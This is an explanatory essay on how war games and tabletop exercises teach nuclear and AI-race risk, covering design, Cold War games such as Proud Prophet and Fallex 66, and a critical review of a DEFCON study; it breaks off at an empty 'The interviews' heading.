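# War Games and Tabletop Exercises for Teaching AI and Nuclear Risk

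## What these exercises are and how learning from them can be measured

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences, with no real forces involved. Prussian officers began training this way in the 1820s. Universities, think tanks, government departments and AI safety groups now use war games to teach people about nuclear crises and the competition to build advanced AI. They reason that someone who has had to make such decisions, even in a game, understands them better than someone who has only read about them.

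In a classroom exercise on a nuclear crisis, twelve students might read a two-page briefing about two nuclear-armed states, a sunken frigate and an ultimatum. They split into two cabinets of six, one for each state, and sit in separate rooms. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, gives each cabinet fifteen minutes to choose a response. Seven minutes in, one cabinet learns from a note that satellites have spotted the other side's missile launchers leaving their base. It puts its bombers on alert. The other cabinet had moved the launchers only to protect them from an air strike, and it now takes the alert for the start of one. An hour later, both sides have escalated further than anyone intended. The facilitator stops play, brings the students into one room and asks them what they thought was happening.

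The note about the launchers is an inject, a new piece of information or an event that players receive during the exercise. Escalation follows, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that can go as far as the use of nuclear weapons. The conversation at the end is the debrief, in which participants examine what happened and why.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting hours, in which participants respond to a scenario that a facilitator presents in stages. Only some tabletop exercises are also war games. Under the definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, players in a war game must make decisions, face friction (an opponent, scarce resources, missing information) and then respond to the consequences of those decisions. A tabletop exercise does not meet this definition if the next stage is the same whatever the participants choose.

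A serious game is a game that someone makes or uses for a purpose other than entertainment, though it may originally have been a hobby game. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) reports that on the morning Iraq attacked Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked the designer of the commercial board game *Gulf Strike* for a game of the crisis. He adapted *Gulf Strike*, and play began that afternoon. In role-play, each person acts for an assigned figure or organisation and pursues its aims. An exercise can consist entirely of role-play or include it as one part.

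### The parts of a design

The designer of such an exercise has to choose the roles, the scenario, the information each player gets, the actions players may take, the method for deciding results, the timing and the debrief.

Players receive aims along with their roles. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises designers to give players their goals and victory conditions at the outset, unless inventing goals is the point of the game. The opposing "red" team often has less freedom than it appears to, because organisers may steer it so that play reaches the topics they care about. This is reasonable in a lesson, but it means players should not treat the team's behaviour as evidence of how a real adversary would act.

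The scenario is the real or fictional backstory that explains how the crisis arose. Information can be open to all or split between the players. *Types of Wargame*, a guide by the wargamers' group Wargame Developments, describes the classic nineteenth-century layout, with red players in one room, blue players in another, and an umpire making decisions in a third. Permitted actions range from those on a hand of cards to anything a player can describe and the facilitator finds plausible.

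Organisers choose how long players get to decide and how much simulated time each turn covers. A nuclear crisis can run in close to real time, but a game about AI development has to fit years into an afternoon. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, noticed a drawback of long turns in climate exercises, where the consequences that organisers announce start to feel arbitrary when decades must pass between decisions.

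### Free play and fixed rules

Adjudication means deciding the results of players' actions, and designers have argued about how to do it for as long as war games have existed. The first Prussian umpires worked from complex rules. According to Wargame Developments, this was so slow that many later umpires dropped the rules and ruled on what seemed militarily probable. The UK Ministry of Defence calls these two methods rigid and free adjudication. It adds a semi-rigid method, in which an adjudicator may overrule the result the rules give, and a consensual one, in which players and adjudicators agree on an outcome.

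Free play lets players use their own knowledge and try things the designer never thought of. Bartels, co-director of the Center for Gaming at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, considers it well suited to experienced students who can teach one another. But the instructor cannot follow every conversation, and Bartels sees "a very real chance" that play will fix wrong ideas firmly in players' minds. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report that outcomes in their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. They also found it hard to identify patterns across those games because each had developed differently.

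Fixed rules make sessions comparable and let a sceptic read the rulebook and object to it. They suit lessons about how a system works. A simple example is a ten-minute classroom version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the instructor sets all the conditions. However, students absorb the designer's assumptions along with the lesson, and Bartels warns that a game built to sell may be a poor model of its subject. Complicated rules also take time to learn. Combe (2021), in *Educational Wargaming*, describes a card game about the Able Archer 83 nuclear scare whose players said they had spent their first session learning how to play.

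Most designs mix the two methods, but an adjudicator who can overrule the dice will be tempted to replace a freak result with a sensible one. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that this can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. This is a serious problem for exercises on nuclear war and AI catastrophe, because the unlikely result may be what the exercise is meant to explore.

### Four aims that organisers mix

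Organisers may want to teach players something, rehearse a response that players will one day have to carry out, collect research data by watching them, or persuade them that a risk is real. Many want several of these. Francis McHugh, in a 1966 manual that the UK handbook quotes, advised designers to choose one primary objective, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information about decisions. These objectives benefit different people, so a record of what thirty players chose may be excellent research even if the players learned nothing.

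Teaching is the hardest purpose to design a game for. The blog post *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007) summarises a book chapter in which Parson doubted that games can do much to teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex policy problem. The game's lesson would have to be true, important and fairly lasting, and it must not be outweighed in practice by other factors that the players understand better than the designers. A teacher of first-year students can often meet that standard, but a think tank that invites serving officials may not.

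Rehearsal is closer to a drill. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, exercise staff generally evaluate people on how well they follow plans and procedures, while a war game encourages players to decide for themselves and try something different.

These exercises are hard to study because each session is a single, complicated event. Different players would have acted differently, so nobody can repeat a game exactly, and a handful of sessions is a very small sample. In an alarming case that Parson takes from a history of nuclear planning, the director of a US Air Force war game concluded from it that the United States could force concessions from the Soviet Union by using nuclear weapons selectively on military targets, without setting off a general nuclear war. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) argues that a game can yield sound knowledge of cause and effect but can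 never be truly predictive, because thousands of small accidents shape a real war.

There is some evidence, however, that role-playing helps people predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people, including experts, did badly at forecasting what parties to a conflict would decide when they only imagined themselves in another's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the real decisions. But unaided guessing is a weak baseline, so this result does not mean that a single session can be treated as a forecast.

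Games may be most effective at persuasion. Perla and McGrady (2011) recount in *Why Wargaming Works* that the White House ran a war game on biological terrorism in March 1998. On 10 April President Clinton held a special cabinet meeting on the subject, then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. He had also been reading a thriller about a bioterrorist attack, which had alarmed him more than his official briefings, so nobody can say how much the game influenced the request. Games can also persuade people of false things. Parson mentions the rigged Japanese naval games that misled senior decision-makers into authorising the Battle of Midway.

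Mixed aims make an exercise's outcome harder to interpret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) give two purposes for Intelligence Rising, their role-play of the race to advanced AI. They use it to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Both purposes are legitimate, but if organisers build a game partly to make a danger vivid, it is weak evidence about the real world when players keep running into that danger.

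### When role-play suits a problem

Parson set three conditions for using role-play: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options open to those parties are ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. Avin and colleagues adopt these conditions for AI.

An example from Parson's own field shows the reason for the first condition. An economist can project how millions of motorists will respond to a fuel price, because they act through a market. But the effect of an American carbon tax also depends on how OPEC, the oil exporters' group, responds, which market models don't predict. When the parties who matter are few, large and strategic, somebody has to think as each of them, and several people playing one party each do this better than one analyst imagining them all in turn. The second condition rules out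 problems that a formal model could handle. A model can only compare the options its builder included, whereas players may think of others. The third condition is needed because a policy may fail when it is carried out, as ministries, armies and companies each follow their own routines.

Nuclear crises and AI races appear to meet all three conditions. Yet the conditions show only that role-play is a sensible way to explore a problem, and they make teaching harder, because where the options are poorly known, the organisers do not know the right answers either. If a player leaves with a firm lesson about how an AI race ends, nobody can confirm that it is correct.

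### Kolb's cycle and the debrief

Game designers most often borrow their theory of learning from David Kolb, who developed it further with Alice Kolb. It describes learning as a four-step cycle in which people have a concrete experience, reflect on it, generalise from it, and try out the new idea in action. For example, a student in the frigate crisis puts the bombers on alert and watches the other side panic. She asks herself why, and concludes that a defensive move can look like an attack to the other side. In the next round she sends a message before she moves anything, and the result starts the cycle again.

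Combe matches these steps to the phases of a game. Players apply the general ideas when they read the rules and plan a strategy, try things out and gain experience during play, and reflect through feedback during the game and discussion after it. Under time pressure they get little chance to reflect, and they see the crisis from only one side. The student who alerted her bombers cannot discover during play that the launchers had moved for protection, so somebody has to tell her.

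Combe's team, students at the US Marine Corps staff college, neglected reflection in their first design and held a guided group discussion after play mainly to assess the game. They then noticed that players were learning during the discussion itself, as people who had played differently compared what had happened to them. Crookall and Promduangsri (2018), in *Learning from geoscience games through debriefing*, go further and argue that participants learn most during the debrief.

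The other reason for a debrief is that experience can teach the wrong thing. Perla and McGrady hold that a game gives players a "synthetic experience" closer to real life than a book or film, and that players take it to heart "for good or ill". The brain science they offer in support is weak. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, which they admit does not prove much. Parson, who does not rely on neuroscience, also worries that vivid experience makes people too confident in conclusions drawn from a single case.

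In a good debrief, players learn what each side hid, review the choices they rejected, and discuss whether the result would have been the same with other players or another roll of the dice. The debrief also has to separate judgement from luck. Rubel points out that right decisions do not guarantee success in war, and the same is true in a game. A player whose gamble on a nuclear threat succeeded needs to learn that the success does not prove the decision was right.

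### Four levels of evidence

Evaluators of training commonly sort their evidence into four levels, a scheme that goes back to Donald Kirkpatrick. The levels are reaction (whether players valued the exercise), learning (whether their knowledge, skill or attitude changed), behaviour (whether they acted differently later) and results (whether their institution changed).

Players' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect. Avin and colleagues report that satisfaction with their AI game appeared high and that most players were interested in playing again. Enjoyment matters because bored players learn little, but players can also enjoy a game that misinforms them.

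Evaluators usually measure learning by testing players before and after play. These tests are easy to get wrong. For example, Combe's team wrote a test with terms that appeared nowhere in the game materials, so they were unsure whether the game taught the concepts behind those terms.

Evidence about behaviour has to come from later, real situations, so it bears on transfer, which means applying what was learned in a game to a real situation. The standard example is the US Navy between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that its students had played the war with Japan so often that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", apart from the kamikaze attacks. His testimony is impressive, but it is one man's recollection, offered to the college that had run the games. Bartels adds that the benefit came from decades of repeated play supported by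 a research staff, which a single afternoon's game cannot match. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency played a war game in July 2004, but according to Perla and McGrady, this did not seem to help it respond effectively to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005.

The UK Ministry of Defence cites Major General Grierson's game of 1905, a five-month simulation of a war between Germany and France, as an example of a wargame that had results. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before help could arrive. One of the game's designers made sure that Parliament heard about it, and the army reworked its mobilisation plans. This is about as good as such evidence gets, because the game exposed a specific fault that people then fixed. But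 the ministry claims too much when it lists the Entente Cordiale among the game's consequences, because Britain and France had signed it in April 1904, the year before the game.

Most claims about these exercises concern learning, and good evidence for such claims requires a test before play and a control group. Suppose a class averages 75 per cent on a test about nuclear crises after playing a game. Without an earlier test, nobody knows whether the students could have scored as well before playing, and people who volunteer for a game about nuclear war or AI have often read about the subject already. Even if the class averaged 60 per cent before play, the 15-point gain might not come from the game. The students have now seen the questions twice, and the subject is fresh in their minds, a bias that Combe notes in tests of this kind.

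To compare the game with a lecture, the teacher splits the class at random. Half play the game, the other half hear a lecture of the same length, and both take the same two tests. If the game group goes from 60 to 75 and the lecture group from 60 to 72, the game group has gained 3 points more, which in a small class may be chance. The game's advantage would have looked far larger against a control group that did nothing. The timing of the second test also matters. A test before the debrief measures the effect of play alone, a test after it measures the effect of the whole session, and only a test some weeks later shows whether the learning lasted.

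When an evaluation measures attitudes, a control group can establish that the game made players more worried about nuclear war or AI. Greater worry doesn't show that they understand the risk any better, because a frightening and inaccurate game would produce the same figures. To measure understanding, the evaluator also has to test what the players know.

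## Cold War games played by officials

American officials played nuclear crisis games for much of the Cold War, but there is no sign that anyone tested the players before and after. Historians rely on rulebooks, transcripts, one survey and many recollections. The format came largely from RAND, where two departments built rival games in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game.

### Two games at RAND

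*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. The mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies, so they tried to settle everything in the rules. Players managed nineteen countries between them, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They traded, formed alliances, sabotaged one another and went to war, with their boards in plain view. The rules included a table of nuclear damage, in which one entry had a hydrogen-bomb attack destroying half of a country's capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its armed forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought of the player as "something like an analogue computer" that took in stimuli and produced decisions. In one early game the United States and the Soviet Union opened by bombing each other, and a third player, in charge of an invented Middle East, occupied them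 both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues wrote a game with almost no fixed rules, and their department played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They wrote down each move, dated it and handed it to referees, who rejected anything the real government could not have done. The referees also decided who learned of each move, and could leak part of it, or a false version, to the other side. A separate group played "nature" and introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the game in any of the four rounds. Three senior diplomats from the State Department joined the last round,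 which took up nearly all the players' working time for a month.

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) listed education among the game's main benefits, along with trying out strategies and finding research questions. Goldhamer and Speier thought players had gained a new understanding of the pressure and uncertainty under which governments make foreign policy. W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 of a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print turned cautious once they had to choose, and Davison believed they judged real decisions differently afterwards.

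Emery argues that the social scientists' game produced restraint because its realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their consciences, while the mathematicians' abstract game engaged neither. This is plausible, but the two games differed in almost every other way. The social scientists recruited regional experts and diplomats and gave referees a veto. The mathematicians' game had only one political scientist among its players, and a hydrogen bomb was an ordinary move with a known price. A few rounds of each game are not enough to separate the effect of realism from the other differences, and Emery concedes that it is uncertain why the mathematicians were so ready to use nuclear weapons.

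### From RAND to the Pentagon

One diplomat who played in 1956 was so impressed with the game as a training method that by 1958 the State Department was considering it for its own institute. Davison took the game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it and had run nine large exercises by 1964. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture to the Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) admitted that eyebrows still went up "at the notion of grown men playing such games". In the early 1960s the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces, set up its own agency to run political-military games for officials from across the government.

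These games usually had a Blue team for the United States, a Red team for its main opponent and a control team that played everybody else. Blue and Red sat in separate rooms with the same opening scenario. Each team debated what to do, then sent control a written move listing its actions, its messages to other governments and its goals. Control compared the moves, decided what had happened, advanced the clock by hours or weeks and issued a new scenario. If Blue wrote that it was sending an armed convoy to West Berlin, control might tell Red only that trucks were moving. In the Pentagon's larger games, working-level officials played for several days, and their superiors came in for an hour or two at a time to review the options and approve a move. In the debrief, everyone compared what each side had intended with what the other had understood.

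Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND and later won a Nobel Prize, ran games of this kind for the Kennedy administration. He argued that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst who writes out both sides of a crisis also knows what each side means, and so cannot misread a signal as a real opponent would. In a game, a separate team plays the opponent, and it may misread signals because it has been in another room dealing with other concerns. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who has written on nuclear strategy since the 1980s, makes a similar case in a book extract published by Macmillan. He calls games the only method he knows that turns up things nobody had thought of.

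This argument supports using games to find possibilities, but not to judge how likely they are. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) describe the common complaint that free-form games produced no tangible research results.

John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. He was well placed to compare them, but he did not say that playing had helped him.

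The Joint Staff ran the Sigma games on Vietnam from 1962 to 1967. According to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, the games repeatedly led to the conclusion that strategic bombing would not win the war and would draw the United States into a costly quagmire, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. There is little evidence that this altered any key decision. A game can therefore give senior people a sound warning without changing what their institution does.

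### Why players held back

Unlike most real crises, these games left written records of officials arguing about nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972. The players were diplomats, military officers and civilian strategists, some of them very senior. They used nuclear weapons in two of the games. Emery adds that in the MIT games where this happened, American troops were facing serious defeat, and the players later regretted the decision.

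Pauly sorted the players' reasons for restraint into five kinds. Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games. In nine, players thought nuclear weapons had no practical use in the situation, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation or their own. They raised ethical objections in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

In *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's study, Ludvik (2019) finds about a quarter of these classifications debatable. For example, players in a 1972 game called Epsilon feared escalation, but they also saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. Pauly classified their restraint as deterrence alone. Ludvik also asks how tempting nuclear weapons were in each scenario. Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood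 by, the players' restraint is not puzzling. Some of the 24 games without nuclear use may therefore provide very little evidence about restraint.

An MIT exercise called Detex is better evidence than the overall count. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons look as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American team still did not see how using them would deter further attack.

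Pauly and Emery also have to explain why players rarely spoke of morality. Ludvik takes this as a sign that policymakers did not share a strong moral taboo against nuclear use. Emery thinks players kept moral doubts to themselves because their profession treated such talk as naive. The transcripts cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain only what players were willing to say in front of colleagues.

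The officials were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. So if a class ends its crisis with a nuclear strike, that does not show that a cabinet would do the same. Researchers learned all of this from the games, but playing may not have made the officials any more cautious.

### Proud Prophet, 1983

The players in Proud Prophet showed far less restraint. The Pentagon ran this game for about two weeks in June 1983 at the National War College in Washington. Accounts usually credit Schelling with the design. Bracken, who gives the fullest account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), reports that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in secret. The players worked from the real American war plans, which the military rarely showed to game designers.

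Officials used the game to test the strategies of the time. One was to fire a limited number of nuclear weapons, hoping to shock Moscow into a ceasefire. According to Bracken, the Red team saw these strikes as an attack on the Soviet Union's whole way of life and replied with an enormous salvo, and Blue responded in kind. He puts the death toll of the first exchanges at half a billion, with at least as many people likely to die later from radiation and starvation.

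*Nuclear War Games* (2024), a post about the game on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes a stage when the fighting was still mostly "tactical" and the players had taken care to spare the continental United States and European Russia. Casualties had already exceeded those of the Second World War. Neither side would consider surrender, and the players had become genuinely angry with each other. The post suggests that real leaders might become angry too, a possibility strategists leave out when they assume opponents are rational.

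These players went much further than those in Pauly's games usually did, probably in large part because the organisers of Proud Prophet required them to carry out plans that called for nuclear weapons. The game therefore tested the plans at least as much as the people. It exposed a weakness in the plans, since limited strikes would end a war only if the enemy read them as limited. One game cannot show how often an enemy would misread them.

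Bracken also claims that the result shocked the leadership and caused ideas such as limited nuclear war and launching on warning of an attack to lose favour in Washington. If he is right, this is one of very few cases in which a nuclear war game changed an institution. The declassified record does not establish his claim. The Defense Department has released the game's after-action report only with heavy deletions, and even the full report could not show what officials later did in response to the game. No known directive or revised war plan cites the game as its reason.

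The dates also cast doubt on the claim. Ronald Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, fourteen months before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That August, Weinberger wrote to newspaper editors to deny that the administration thought such a war winnable. The public language was therefore softening before anyone played Proud Prophet. The formal guidance hardly changed. Reagan's directive of October 1981, which required the United States to be able to prevail in a nuclear war, stayed in force until Bill Clinton replaced it in 1997.

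Officials had other reasons to think again in 1983. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. In November NATO's Able Archer exercise, now a subject for classroom games, alarmed some Soviet officials. Proud Prophet may well have shaken the people who played it, including Weinberger, and it could have strengthened doubts they already had. The larger claim that it changed American strategy depends mainly on an account Bracken published 29 years later.

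### Fallex 66

The West German government had much less freedom in Fallex 66, an 18-day exercise that NATO held in October 1966. Participants practised using the alliance's alert systems and making the decisions needed to move from peace to war, including the release of nuclear weapons. NATO wrote the basic story and each country added its own domestic troubles. *Self-annihilation, nuclear play and West Germany's compulsion to repeat*, a study based on German and British archives, describes how the government chose to play in its nuclear bunker near Bonn, which it had prepared for 1,200 officials and soldiers. High-ranking civil servants stood in for the president and the chancellor.

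In the first part, called Top Gear, politicians dealt with riots, refugees and an invasion, and had to decide whether to press Washington to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, persuaded an emergency parliament that "defensive" nuclear weapons fired on West German soil would calm the conflict. The Soviet side then retreated and the politicians went home. The military stayed to simulate a full nuclear war and then the resupply of the remaining forces. By the end, the two sides had made 340 nuclear strikes on northern West Germany alone.

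The politicians' choices had little effect on this story. When they refused to let the army clear civilians off the motorways by force, messages about a worsening situation kept arriving until they gave in. They had no way to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Much of Fallex 66 would not have met NATO's later definition of a war game, and it was closer to a drill. Officials could learn from it whom to call, which forms to use and how long an order took, all of which a government needs to know, but they got no practice in avoiding the war. Britain's military chiefs drew "valuable lessons particularly in nuclear play" from it, but these were procedural lessons for the organisers, and no one appears to have checked what the people in the bunker had learned.

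The details soon reached the press. Critics objected more to the emergency powers that officials had rehearsed in the bunker than to the imaginary destruction of the country. The laws behind those powers, which would shift authority from parliament to the government in a crisis, were highly contentious, and parliament did not pass them until 1968. Students protested, and newspapers also reported drinking and late parties underground. An earlier exercise in the series, Fallex 62, had caused a bigger scandal when the magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed how badly prepared the country was for war and the state tried to shut the magazine down.

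The archival study interprets Fallex 66 as a Freudian compulsion, in which West Germany re-enacted the wartime bombing of its cities to feel in control of it. This is hard to accept as an explanation of the players' behavior, because NATO had written the basic story and its strategy already called for using nuclear weapons first. The later Wintex 85 exercise is more revealing, because the West German government asked for nuclear weapons even though NATO had designed the exercise so that nobody would need them. The request may have become a habit after nearly two decades of exercises in which it was the expected move. Officials may also have believed in the strategy, and the study offers no way to tell which explanation is right.

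### What players said they had learned

The best evidence from this period about learning is a survey of the MIT games. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) contacted all 148 people who had played in Bloomfield's nine exercises, and 82 replied. Almost two-thirds of those who answered the question called their involvement extreme or intense. About 70 per cent of respondents said they had learned something, most often about how governments plan foreign policy. Of 34 respondents who worked in policy planning, 19 said the experience had been of practical value in their jobs.

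Barringer and Whaley concluded that "sensitizing" described the effect on players better than "learning" did, because players mostly became more aware of things they already knew. The ratings were consistent with this, since academics rated games most useful for teaching, State Department staff for policy planning and Defense Department staff for training. The claim is modest and believable, but it means that games do less for people who start with little knowledge.

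Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, collected up to six years after play by the centre that ran the games. Barringer and Whaley warned of possible bias and said they were not tracing cause and effect. They made one comparison that relied on more than players' opinions of their own learning. They took fourteen decisions from past games and asked respondents what the United States would probably do in each situation and how it would turn out. People who had played the relevant game answered much like those who had not.

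Barringer and Whaley were pleased with this result, because critics had feared that players would fix on the outcome they had seen and lose flexibility in a real crisis. But the result also counts against the belief that the games changed how people thought about those crises. The evidence is weak either way, because only eight to seventeen respondents had played any one game. The people they were compared with had all played other games in the series, so the comparison could not detect a general effect of gaming.

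Secrecy makes the Pentagon's games even harder to assess. Outsiders could not interview the players at the time, and by the time the files opened, many players had died or had told their stories many times. The files were also more likely to record the moves and the final discussion than what players did at work afterwards, which evaluators would need to know to show a change in behaviour.

Every player also knew that no one would die. In the MIT survey, about a third said they had taken more risks in the game than they would have expected, and 12 per cent said they had taken fewer. Davison, however, had seen RAND's players act more cautiously than their published views suggested. Both effects may be real, since players can take more risks because the missiles are imaginary but still be careful when a superior is watching.

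## DEFCON and the Nuclear Biscuit: computer and virtual reality simulations of nuclear war

Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal compared people who played DEFCON, a commercial computer game about nuclear war, with people who learned about the subject in some other way. The British studio Introversion Software released the game in 2006. A computer game suits an experiment well because it needs no facilitator. The organisers of the Cold War games do not appear to have made a similar comparison.

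### How DEFCON works

The screen shows a glowing outline of the world on a dark background, like the control room map in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Each player commands one region, such as Europe or Russia. The game counts down through five stages, named after the US military's alert levels, and no player can stop the countdown. At DEFCON 5, the most peaceful stage, players place their missile silos, radar stations, air bases and fleets. Over the next three stages, their ships scout and fight, and their bombers can take off. At DEFCON 1, they can fire nuclear missiles.

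In DEFCON, players see an enemy's forces only when their own radar or scouts detect them. A silo can either shoot down incoming missiles or launch its own, and it needs time to switch. Launching also reveals its position to everyone. Firing early therefore gives up some protection and shows the enemy where to aim, but a player who waits may lose the silos before using them. Under the standard scoring, players gain two points for each million enemy dead and lose one for each million of their own. A player who kills 80 million people and loses 50 million scores 110 points and may well win.

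DEFCON's designers wanted players to feel that they were "trying to win a war that simply cannot be won", according to an article that Waddington, Thomas and colleagues quote in *Education from inside the bunker*. When a missile hits a city, the screen shows a soft white flash and the number of dead. The music is slow and bleak, a woman can be heard crying, and the winner gets a scoreboard but no fanfare. The philosopher Miguel Sicart thinks this can make players reflect. The game is a very violent contest to someone who attends only to the clicks and their results, but players who bring their own values to it notice that the winner has lost almost everything too.

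Players may also find a message harder to ignore when it is in a game's rules than when it is in the story. In *Food Force*, a United Nations game about famine relief, players drop food parcels from a helicopter and can easily forget that the game is about hunger while they concentrate on flying. In DEFCON, players score points by attacking cities, so they can't do well while forgetting that the game is about killing people.

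However, DEFCON's rules leave out false alarms, hotlines and any way to call off the war. A player may learn that such a war is not worth winning, but not how one might start or be prevented. Because the countdown always reaches DEFCON 1, the game could even suggest that war is inevitable, a problem much like the one the politicians faced in Fallex 66.

### The Concordia experiment

Waddington and colleagues recruited 141 students, paid them $15 each and told them only that the study concerned violence and learning. They turned away anyone who had never played a video game, because DEFCON is hard to learn. They randomly assigned 68 students to play the tutorial version for 60 to 75 minutes. The other 73 spent 45 minutes reading from a folder of fifteen news articles from 2010 and 2011, on subjects such as Iran's missiles, North Korea's threats and uranium smuggling in Moldova.

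Both groups rated their agreement with twelve statements about nuclear weapons and nuclear power on a five-point scale, before and after. The statements came from a 1986 questionnaire, and the researchers reworded and reordered them for the second round so that students could not repeat their earlier answers. Totals could range from 12 to 60, and higher scores were supposed to mean a more negative attitude to nuclear war. The researchers left two readers with missing data out of the analysis.

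| Average score | Readers, before and after | Players, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all twelve statements | 35.87 → 39.64 | 35.75 → 38.65 |
| There will be a nuclear war in the next ten years | 2.92 → 3.15 | 2.88 → 2.76 |
| I would not survive a nuclear war | 3.63 → 3.44 | 3.53 → 3.62 |
| Canada should not supply other countries with nuclear power plants | 2.41 → 3.90 | 2.60 → 3.44 |

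The readers' total rose by 3.8 points and the players' by 2.9, so the articles shifted attitudes slightly more than the game did, and in less time. Waddington and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, with a p-value of .03. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two treatments had the same effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. But the test statistic they report, F(1,126) = 2.04, corresponds to a p-value of about .16, so either the statistic or the reported p-value must be wrong. If the p-value is wrong, the experiment found no reliable overall difference between playing and reading.

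The paper's abstract lists three statements on which the groups differed, but its results section identifies only two. Readers came to think a nuclear war within ten years was more likely, while players came to think it was slightly less likely. Players became slightly more pessimistic about surviving one, while readers became slightly less pessimistic. All these shifts were smaller than a quarter of a point. Waddington and colleagues suggest that DEFCON made nuclear war look so catastrophic that players expected governments to avoid it. If so, the game may have given some players a false sense of security.

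Whether the count is two or three matters because the researchers tested twelve statements. If the game and the articles had identical effects, at least one of the twelve comparisons would still be "significant" at the .05 threshold 46 per cent of the time, two or more would be about 12 per cent of the time, and three or more only about 2 per cent. These figures are a rough guide, because they assume that the answers are independent of each other, which is not quite true. Chance could therefore plausibly explain two differences, though three would be fairly hard to explain that way. A common precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about .004. The p-values for the two statements were .02 and .03, so neither meets that stricter threshold.

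Waddington and colleagues conclude that both treatments worked because scores rose in both groups. This is their weakest inference, since the study had no untreated group and the conclusion depends on comparing answers to two differently worded questionnaires. For example, the first questionnaire included the statement "I have never really worried about nuclear war", which was paired with "I worry a lot about nuclear war" in the second. Scores on this pair fell in both groups, but a student who worries now and then would disagree with both statements and be scored as less worried the second time.

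The statement about power plants shows the problem even more clearly. It produced the largest rise among the players, though DEFCON has no power plants. The first version called exporting them a good idea and the second called it a bad one, which alone may have changed the answers. Both groups saw the same wording, so comparing them is still fair. But this statement accounts for three-quarters of the readers' overall advantage, and the readers had just read about Iran and smuggled uranium. Without the statement, readers gained 2.3 points and players 2.1.

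#### Women and infrequent gamers

After playing DEFCON, students who often played video games had a total only half a point higher, while the totals of occasional and infrequent gamers each rose by about 4.5. Waddington and colleagues suspect that frequent gamers are used to simulated violence, which seems plausible. Infrequent gamers also shifted more after playing than after reading, although only thirteen of them played. This may be the study's most useful result for teachers, since it suggests that the game works best on the students least likely to choose it themselves.

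Women's attitudes changed more than men's. The average of the published subgroup figures, weighted by size, is a rise of about 4.2 points for women who played and 2.2 for men. But among readers the figures were 4.9 and 2.5, so women responded more strongly to both treatments and the game had no special effect on them. Some of the subgroups are also tiny. Women who often played video games became nearly six points less negative about nuclear war after DEFCON, but that subgroup had only four members.

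Random assignment did not balance the groups perfectly either. Women made up half of the readers but only a third of the players, which by itself would make the readers' average shift look somewhat larger. Such imbalances arise by chance in small experiments, and a second experiment is the best way to find out how much they matter. Averages across many studies of games are more reliable than any one comparison of this size.

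#### What the random assignment supports

Because students were randomly assigned to the groups, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to what they did in that hour. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that an hour of DEFCON and 45 minutes of news reading left students with similar attitudes.

The study does not show that any change lasted, because the students answered the second questionnaire at the end of the session. It also does not show that they knew more, since nobody asked them what a missile silo is for or how a false alarm might happen. They faced no later decision that would have shown whether their judgement had improved.

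#### The interviews

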